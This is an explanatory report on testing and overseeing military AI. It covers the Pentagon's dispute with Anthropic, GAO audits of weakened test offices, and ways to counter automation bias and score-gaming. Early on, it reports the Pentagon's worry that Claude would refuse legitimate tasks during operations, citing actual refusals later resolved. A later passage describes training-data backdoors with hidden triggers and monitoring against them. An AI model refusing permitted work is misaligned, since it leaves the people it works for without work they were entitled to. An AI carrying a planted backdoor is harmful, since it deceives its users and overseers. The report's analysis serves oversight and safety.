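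KJZZ reports that, since Parnell's assurance, Hegseth has announced a command focused on developing autonomous weapons, including drones. The announcement is consistent with that assurance only if Parnell meant weapons that operate with no human involvement and the new command won't field any.

In March, Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws. A California court struck down one ban in August, finding that it unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

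The appeals judges accepted the Pentagon's fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). As evidence, the government cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The court split two to one. Anthropic later resolved the refusals and has challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

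Both sides were therefore arguing about reliability. Anthropic feared that a weapon running on its model would attack the wrong target, and the Pentagon feared that the model would refuse a legitimate task. A realistic test could measure how often each happens. But Amodei gave no error rates, and the court considered only particular incidents. The judges ruled on whether the Pentagon's concern was legally reasonable and did not decide whether Claude is ready for lethal use.

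Anthropic's two limits also allowed the most common military use, in which Claude helps with intelligence analysis or planning and people make the decisions. The company's argument therefore barely addresses whether those people catch Claude's mistakes.

### What the auditors found

GAO published two reports in 2026 on the offices that should notice when a system isn't ready. The first, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), covers the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons.

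In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support, Military Times reports. He said the change would save $300 million a year and improve the forces' readiness. The office had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It lost two directorates, one of which had dealt with emerging technologies.

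The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight, so the staff cuts don't account for every removal. Even with the shorter list, the office has nearly four programmes per civilian post, up from about two before the cuts.

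Staff told GAO that the reorganisation had left them with more programmes, or with programmes in fields they didn't know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months. GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but staff said it raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a route designed for rapid fielding, and its staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid tests. The office's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website by 31 July, according to a letter from members of Congress who oppose the cuts, published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

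These figures cover all kinds of weapons, but GAO's October report dealt with AI specifically. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By April, the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 actions in its 2022 plan for responsible AI, according to Military Times. A council meant to help the Pentagon's branches solve problems together didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

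GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know about monitoring after deployment. The principles come from a memo rather than a binding instruction, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to staff the division and give the council a charter. But officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. GAO notes that the 2022 plan presented responsible AI as a way to speed adoption, because people hesitate to use systems they don't trust. On that reasoning, the vacancies could slow the rollout that Hegseth wants.

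Both reports show a greater risk of failure, but neither proves that one has occurred in the field. Military Times reports that GAO confirmed no case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected problem. That is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer testers is less likely to find such a case.

### Where the two sides part

Supporters and critics of early fielding both accept that new systems make mistakes, but they disagree about whether an army can reverse those mistakes and whether anyone will record them.

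Hegseth's "85% solution" works well for some equipment. Suppose the Army wants a drone that flies 20 kilometres and gets one that flies 17. Crews know its range and can plan around it until a better version arrives. They can't plan in the same way around a classifier that is right 85% of the time, because they don't know which 15% of its labels are wrong.

Suppose an army could field a system now or test it first for $T$ months. Let $p$ be the probability that the system has a serious fault. A sound system saves $g$ lives a month, after subtracting the deaths it causes, while a faulty one costs $h$ lives a month on balance. If the army fields the system now, it takes $t$ months to notice a fault and withdraw it, where $t$ is no more than $T$. If testing would find the fault, fielding now is better on average when

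$$(1-p) \times g \times T > p \times h \times t.$$

Suppose testing takes six months, the chance of a fault is 40%, a sound system saves eight lives a month and a faulty one loses 20 a month. Fielding the system now then saves more lives than waiting only if the army would notice a fault within 3.6 months. If the army notices after one month, early fielding saves about 21 lives on average. If it takes all six months, early fielding loses about 19. Hegseth and his critics could agree on every other number and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about $t$, the time the army would take to notice a fault.

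Detecting an error quickly doesn't help if most of the harm comes at once. A mechanic can put back a healthy part that he removed because software flagged it, but correcting the target record could not undo the strike on the Minab school. Organisations also find it hard to return to manual work once they have cut the staff who did it. The case for fielding AI quickly is therefore much stronger for chatbots and maintenance software than for choosing targets.

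An army can improve software through use only if it notices and records errors, and the US military has done this poorly. US Central Command couldn't tell Airwars whether a particular strike had involved AI. GAO found in a report on AI purchases that the Pentagon's policies, like those of three other agencies, didn't require officials to collect lessons learned.

Ukraine also fields weapons quickly, and it has a stronger reason to hurry than a country at peace because delay leads to more deaths every day. But its points scheme for drone strikes gives officials a checked record of results, although that record covers successes better than mistakes. Crews earn points for verified hits, so they have little reason to report a strike on the wrong target.

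Israel took a different course with Lavender, according to +972's disputed account. Its army checked a sample of the system's names before approving it for wide use, which is more testing than we would expect if it were only racing to field the system. But officers reportedly kept changing the threshold for who counted as a target, so the results may no longer have applied to the list they were using. They were also relying on the system to choose people to kill, so recording a mistake afterwards could help prevent later mistakes but could not help the person already killed.

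## What reduces these risks, and how well does it work?

Most remedies for these failures are older than modern AI. Airports, hospitals and factories have tried several of them, which provides some evidence of their benefits and drawbacks, though little of it comes from armed forces. Each remedy addresses only one part of the problem. Better-trained reviewers catch more mistakes but don't make the model more accurate, and neither they nor a better model will stop soldiers from gaming a score.

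### Keeping people alert

Operators who have never seen a machine fail have little reason to check it, so instructors can make it fail during training. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this on 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with help from software that diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced rare software failures in training checked significantly more of the evidence behind the software's later advice. The researchers warned that this might not be enough to stop people from acting on a false diagnosis.

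The study was small, but its result fits the history of the Patriot crews, who had little practice with cases where the computer was wrong. The method is harder to use with an immature system, because instructors can only show trainees mistakes that someone has already found. Trainees may then watch for absurd labels and still trust plausible ones.

The effect of training also wears off, but planted tests on the job can maintain it. Airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener learns at once whether he caught it. A targeting cell could plant wrong labels in the same way, for example by showing an analyst a known water tanker in a box marked "launcher".

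Planted tests help partly because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Wolfe and colleagues later found in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007) that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones afterwards. The volunteers were searching images themselves rather than checking a machine's output, but a good classifier's errors are also rare.

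Planting errors adds little review time. If an analyst reviews 1,000 boxes in a shift at 30 seconds each, 20 planted ones add ten minutes. They also let the unit measure the share of errors its reviewers catch, which it otherwise could not do. If the reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%.

The accuracy of that figure depends on how realistic the planted targets are. Crude ones will make reviewers look better than they are, and reviewers may learn to recognise edited pictures. A cell would also need a reliable way to remove every planted target before its list went to anyone with a weapon.

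#### Asking for the person's judgement first

An interface can ask analysts what they see before it shows the machine's label. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design and two similar ones, one that made people wait for the advice and one that showed it only on request. The 199 participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when advice and an explanation appeared immediately. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so an army that chooses its software by user ratings might reject the safest version.

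*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of the same idea with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so the step didn't help them tell good advice from bad. The task didn't take them longer, which surprised the researchers.

The West Point cadets also answered before they saw any advice, so their experiment included this safeguard. They might have followed wrong recommendations more often if the recommendations had appeared with the picture, as labels do in Maven.

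Answering before seeing the AI's answer adds little work for a radiologist who would study the image anyway. It adds much more when the software is meant to save people from looking. Maven can reportedly process 5,000 targets a day, and even a 30-second first look at each would take about 42 hours of work. An army could do this for targets it means to strike, but not for every detection in a wide search.

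#### Explanations

Explanations of an AI's advice can reduce over-trust or make it worse. Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite result from some of its five studies, in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a difficult answer much easier to check.

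These results are compatible. In the earlier formula for when checking is worthwhile, a useful explanation lowers $k$, the effort a check takes. A fluent paragraph explaining why a building is probably a barracks doesn't lower it, because the analyst still has to find the evidence. He could check the claim in seconds if the screen showed the date of the record, the newest image beside the oldest, and the name of whoever last confirmed the classification.

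### Measuring a model before anyone relies on it

The safest way to measure a model's accuracy in real conditions is to run it silently. The army feeds it live data and stores its answers, while staff keep working in the old way and never see them, so the model's mistakes harm nobody. Later, evaluators compare the model's answers and the staff's with what turned out to be true. The Mass General Brigham hospitals tested Epic's second sepsis model this way.

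The army has to pay for both processes during the trial, and useful cases can take a long time to collect. A unit that confirms two enemy launchers a week needs 150 weeks to collect 300. Silent running also can't reveal complacency, since nobody is relying on the tool. To detect complacency, the army needs operational testing, in which ordinary crews use the system in realistic conditions.

It matters who runs the test, because a developer wants to sell the system and a project manager whose funding depends on its use wants to field it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the effect of such incentives in a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers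 assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and spot-checked their work. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then polluted less. Weapons tests differ from pollution audits, but the conflict of interest is the same when a supplier pays for the evaluation of its own product.

Outside testers can also attack the system. An enemy with access to the training data could plant a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until a trigger appears in its input, such as a particular pattern painted on a roof. The National Academies committee considers it impossible in practice to test for every trigger. It recommends a separate monitor that tracks the model's performance in use, and says testers should deliberately make the model fail to check whether the monitor detects it.

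The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to require evidence even earlier. Before winning a contract, a supplier would have to show that its system meets standards such as robustness and explainability, and complete a standard form listing the system's tests, representative training data, known failures and appropriate uses. The form would help buyers compare products, but it could include only the failures known by then, and the 18th Airborne Corps discovered many of Maven's by using it. Systems would therefore still need further tests after purchase.

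### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose an army will accept a classifier only if it fails on fewer than 1% of cases. Testers give it $n$ independent cases and it gets them all right. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of that happening is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

Testers can rule out, at 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make a perfect result less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

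$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 cases and no failures, $p$ is just under 1%. The table gives the exact number of cases needed for other standards and for a test in which the classifier makes one mistake.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

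A classifier can get all 300 cases right and still fail sometimes. Requiring a perfect score can also reject a good system. A classifier with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets the army's standard but has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a mistake. To avoid rejecting good systems, testers have to use more cases and allow some failures.

The test cases also have to be independent and resemble those the system will face in use. If the 300 cases are split equally among desert, forest, snow and city, a perfect score supports a failure rate below 1% only for that equal mixture. For snow alone, 75 successes support only a failure rate below about 4%. To support the 1% claim in each setting, the testers need about 1,200 cases, 300 per setting. They also need new cases whenever the developers have used the old ones to fix the model, because the model can then pass the old cases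 and still fail on similar new ones.

Testers have to start collecting field cases again from zero for each new model. The Pentagon aims to field suppliers' latest models within 30 days of release. That is enough time to run thousands of stored images through each model, but collecting 300 new field cases would require ten a day. Testers would also have to find out whether crews still catch the new model's mistakes.

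#### Where counting failures doesn't work

This arithmetic works only if testers can tell a failure from a success. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary from the US Army War College, argues that testers can do this for a program that labels vehicles but often can't for one that writes plans or judges an enemy's intentions. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a coincidence in the data.

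Pfaff proposes that commanders instead assess how well the whole team of people and machines fits its surroundings, and repeat the assessment in every decision cycle. They would ask whether the team detects what matters, explains it plausibly and corrects itself when events prove it wrong. These questions are sensible but set no clear standard for failure, so a commander who likes the software could always answer yes.

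Staff can still score some parts of a plan. If the software predicts that a bridge will carry tanks, that resupply will take six hours and that the enemy will hold a village, staff can record all three predictions and check them later. The record would show how often the software's predictions are right, even if nobody can say whether the plan was the best one.

### Limits, monitoring and withdrawal

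An army that knows where a model works can forbid its use elsewhere. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which units may use a decision-support system. For example, a classifier might be right on 95% of images in clear weather but 40% in snow. If it snows on 30% of days and use is unrestricted, the classifier is right on 78.5% of images overall. If the commander bans it in snow, it is right on 95% of the images it classifies, but analysts have to work without it on snowy days. They may be tempted to use it anyway, and they will be unsure whether the ban applies in light snow or fog.

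Conditions also change after testing, so someone has to keep measuring the error rate. One scheme is to check 100 random outputs thoroughly every week and raise an alarm at 11 or more errors. If the normal error rate is 5%, chance alone would cause a false alarm about once every 20 months. If the rate jumps to 20%, the alarm has a 99% chance of going off that week. A slow drift is harder to catch. At an error rate of 8%, the alarm goes off in only about 18% of weeks, so detection takes nearly six weeks on average. At ten minutes each, the checks take about 17 hours of work a week.

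These checks require knowing whether each output was correct, which may not be possible in a war. Analysts could compare labels with data from a second sensor or with later photographs, but well-hidden targets would not appear in either.

An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it, so an army can decide in advance what error rate will lead to withdrawal of the tool and who has the authority to order it. Otherwise, people who have come to depend on the tool will have to decide in the middle of an operation. A written rule also speeds up withdrawal after a fault, and the case for early fielding depends on withdrawing faulty tools quickly.

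Maven's users could switch off failing algorithms because they noticed the fault and still knew how to do the job by hand. A unit that has cut its analysts can't easily follow a rule to withdraw a failing tool, so units have to keep some staff in practice, for example by having them work without the tool for a few hours each month. This uses time that the software was meant to save, but it would also show how much the unit's skills have declined.

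### Making gaming less worthwhile

The best defence against gaming is to score something that soldiers can raise only by getting better. A randomised experiment, like the earlier one on checking corners, can show whether a habit meets this standard. For clearing rooms, the army could score how many armed opponents a soldier spots and how many bystanders he shoots by mistake. Eye movements are easier to record in bulk, but they show less of what the army needs to know.

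#### Random audits

Inspectors can't examine everything, but random checks can make dishonesty risky. Benjamin Olken tested this in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), he reported that raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. The effect was substantial, but money still went missing when officials knew auditors were coming.

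The officer in the earlier example was better off lying if the chance of being caught was below 10%. If inspectors detect 80% of the false reports they examine, they have to examine at least 12.5% of all reports to remove that incentive. A unit that files 400 reports a month would need 50 audits a month, which would take 100 hours at two hours each.

The army could get the same result with fewer audits by punishing officers less for admitting shortfalls. If an admission did a fifth as much damage to an officer's career, ten audits a month would be enough.

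Paperwork audits can't catch a soldier who has learned to move his eyes in the right pattern, because his data is genuine. To detect this, the army would have to retest some high scorers in a different exercise. If soldiers with excellent headset scores do no better there than soldiers with average scores, the headset score no longer predicts performance.

#### Coaching instead of careers

If instructors use scores to decide what each soldier should practise and never to decide who is promoted, soldiers have much less to gain from faking them.

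The same measure can give different results depending on what it is used for. *Where All the Children Are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1997) combined earlier studies and found that performance ratings used for decisions such as pay or promotion were about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings used for research or employee development. The difference came mostly from raters inflating their judgements rather than from people gaming software that scored them.

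A promise not to use coaching scores for selection works only if soldiers believe it. If a commander looks at the scores even once when choosing a team, everyone will hear about it. The promise also stops the army from using the scores for selection, which may be why it bought the headset. It could select people with a separate supervised exam and keep the headset for practice.

#### Secrecy and fairness

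Keeping the scoring rule secret makes it harder to game, but a soldier can't challenge a mistake in a rule he can't see. If the eye tracker works badly through his glasses, he may never learn why he failed. Some trainees will also benefit from leaks, because their instructors helped to develop the software and will know how it scores them.

Armies can tell soldiers which skills a test covers, which data it uses and how to appeal, without revealing which exercises they will face. They can draw each soldier's exercises at random from a large collection. Knowing the rules then helps everyone equally, and memorising 200 simulated rooms takes about as much work as learning to clear them. This works less well for scores based on past records, because there are no exercises to vary. In that case, soldiers who can see their own data and correct errors have some protection even if they don't know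 the exact formula.

### Does a second automated check help?

After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven for re-checking the intelligence behind a target. Bloomberg reported dozens of changes to the platform, which can now also help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian, according to a summary in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (September 2026). US Central Command added more public information to the targeting process and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

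Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, rejects Bloomberg's account that staff relied too heavily on Maven. But he confirmed the extra checks in October, saying they cover work "outside the process that we own", according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*.

How much a second check helps depends on whether it fails on the same cases as the first. The share of errors that get past both is

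$$m_1 \times m_{2|1},$$

where $m_1$ is the share that the first check misses and $m_{2|1}$ is the share of those that the second also misses. Imagine that human reviewers and a program each miss 20% of outdated target records. If their failures are unrelated, both miss 4%. If they always fail on the same records, both miss 20%, and the second check adds nothing.

Two checks can miss the same records even when neither influences the other, because some records are hard for everyone. Suppose 70% of outdated records are easy to spot and 30% are hard, and each check misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Each check misses 20% of the outdated records overall, but about 9% get past both, more than twice the 4% expected if their failures were unrelated.

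John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different people independently write 27 programs to the same specification, then ran each program on a million test cases. They reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) that the programs failed on the same cases far more often than chance would explain.

AI systems often have more in common than those programs did. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, which summarises an opinion article, warns that American intelligence agencies may all rely on the same few models and overlapping data. Their reports would then agree without confirming each other. In the article's main example, an analyst's chatbot reportedly misidentified a Chinese ship as carrying nuclear material, and American aircraft took off in response before someone caught the mistake.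 The account is second-hand, but the reasoning about shared models doesn't depend on it.

A second program could have found the school at Minab by checking satellite images or public sources, but not by checking the outdated target database alone. The Decoder describes a proposal to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person. Public maps can also be out of date, and an enemy who knew about the check could list a barracks as a school.

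Computer-vision software would catch more errors if it compared the images for every target. Albergotti reports that reviewers normally look over targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but they request a computer-vision comparison only if they have already noticed something odd.

That would produce false alarms. If ten of 1,000 targets had outdated records, a program that flags 90% of the outdated records and 10% of the rest would raise 108 flags, of which nine would be correct. Analysts would need 54 hours to examine them all at half an hour each. They could probably spare that time if Maven saves anything close to what Sankar claims. He said one person can now do in four hours what used to take 50 people two weeks, which is about 4,000 hours of work.

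But people may check less once they know that software is checking too. If reviewers who used to miss 20% of outdated records start missing 50%, and the program misses half of those, 25% get past both, which is more than before the army added the program.

Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases, according to The Yeshiva World. A wrong record that it flags could therefore reappear in the next target list or mislead someone using another system. Each flag needs a person with the authority to change the record and a deadline for doing so.

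The Pentagon hasn't published how many outdated records the new functions catch or how many false flags they raise. It could find out by adding known outdated records to a practice list, just as airports insert pictures of weapons into baggage scans. Running the functions on the February target list would be a less convincing test, since the developers knew about Minab when they built the functions.

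### Certifying units and recording incidents

Some of CSET's proposals would make these remedies routine in military units. Operators in lethal operations would have to pass an exam for their role. Their units would need regular certification and would share performance data with testers and data scientists. Each unit would have a responsible-AI officer, similar to a safety officer, who teaches people about the system's limits, records mistakes and reports them to a higher authority.

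Recurring certification suits AI because the software, the staff and the enemy all change, but it could become another mandatory task that overloaded units report as done when it isn't. Certifiers would learn more by planting errors in a cell's work and counting how many the cell caught than by asking its commander to confirm that everyone had taken the course. The responsible-AI officer's reports would also be less reliable if the commander who wants to use the system writes his performance report.

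Civil aviation offers a model for incident records. American pilots and controllers can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and the regulator generally waives penalties for those who promptly report an unintentional violation. This removes much of the reason to keep quiet. The reports show what can go wrong, but because they are voluntary, they don't show how often it happens.

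Operators can report only the errors they notice, so a complacent unit might report the fewest incidents. That is a good reason not to reward units for reporting few incidents.

### What the rules require

Rules already call for some of these measures, but the strongest ones cover only part of military AI.

| Rule | What it asks for | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Yes, within the Pentagon, though it isn't a law |
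| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Training that reduces automation bias | No |
| UN expert group's provisional text (May 2025) | Measures to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias | No |

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to judge whether weapons under that office's oversight have met rigorous standards in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to interfere. As the office loses staff and oversees fewer programmes, the same requirement applies to fewer weapons.

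The directive mostly doesn't cover decision-support software such as Maven, the system at the centre of the Minab dispute, because planning software isn't itself a weapon. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review that the directive requires for autonomous weapons when there is an urgent military need.

The directive's future was unsettled in 2026. In June, President Trump ordered national security agencies to speed up their use of AI and told the defence secretary to update departmental policy (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). The aims of his memorandum include reliability and control, but it also cancelled the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject and the accompanying guidance. In July, Tan (2026) was still calling for an update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, arguing that no one can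 agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A rule about such weapons is hard to enforce if officials can't say which systems it covers.

The US military has also revised its guidance on choosing targets. The new version, approved in April, describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. At present, a person initiates them. Under the revised guidance, the military should avoid relying too much on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same reporting. The document also calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. The Pentagon maintains that a person is always involved in critical decisions.

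ARI wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it wouldn't apply to defences that have to react faster. Five seconds would give someone a chance to stop an attack, but it is too short for a proper check, since the West Point cadets had seven or ten seconds just to judge the shape of an aircraft. The requirement also wouldn't have helped at Minab, where planners had chosen the target in advance.

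The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American initiative, urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, the latest count in Kahn and colleagues' May 2026 West Point paper. Endorsing it creates no legal duty, and a state that ignores it faces no penalty.

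It also sets no standard for success. A state could hold a one-hour lecture on automation bias and say it had complied, without measuring whether its operators caught more errors afterwards. A requirement that operators catch, say, 80% of planted errors would be easier to verify, but states would have to agree on how difficult those errors should be.

The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, goes a little further than the declaration in its provisional text. It asks for measures to detect and correct automation bias as well as training to prevent it, though only "as much as possible". The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Its mandate was to report to a conference of the convention's members in late 2026. Even if the members turn the text into a treaty, it will bind only the states that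 join.
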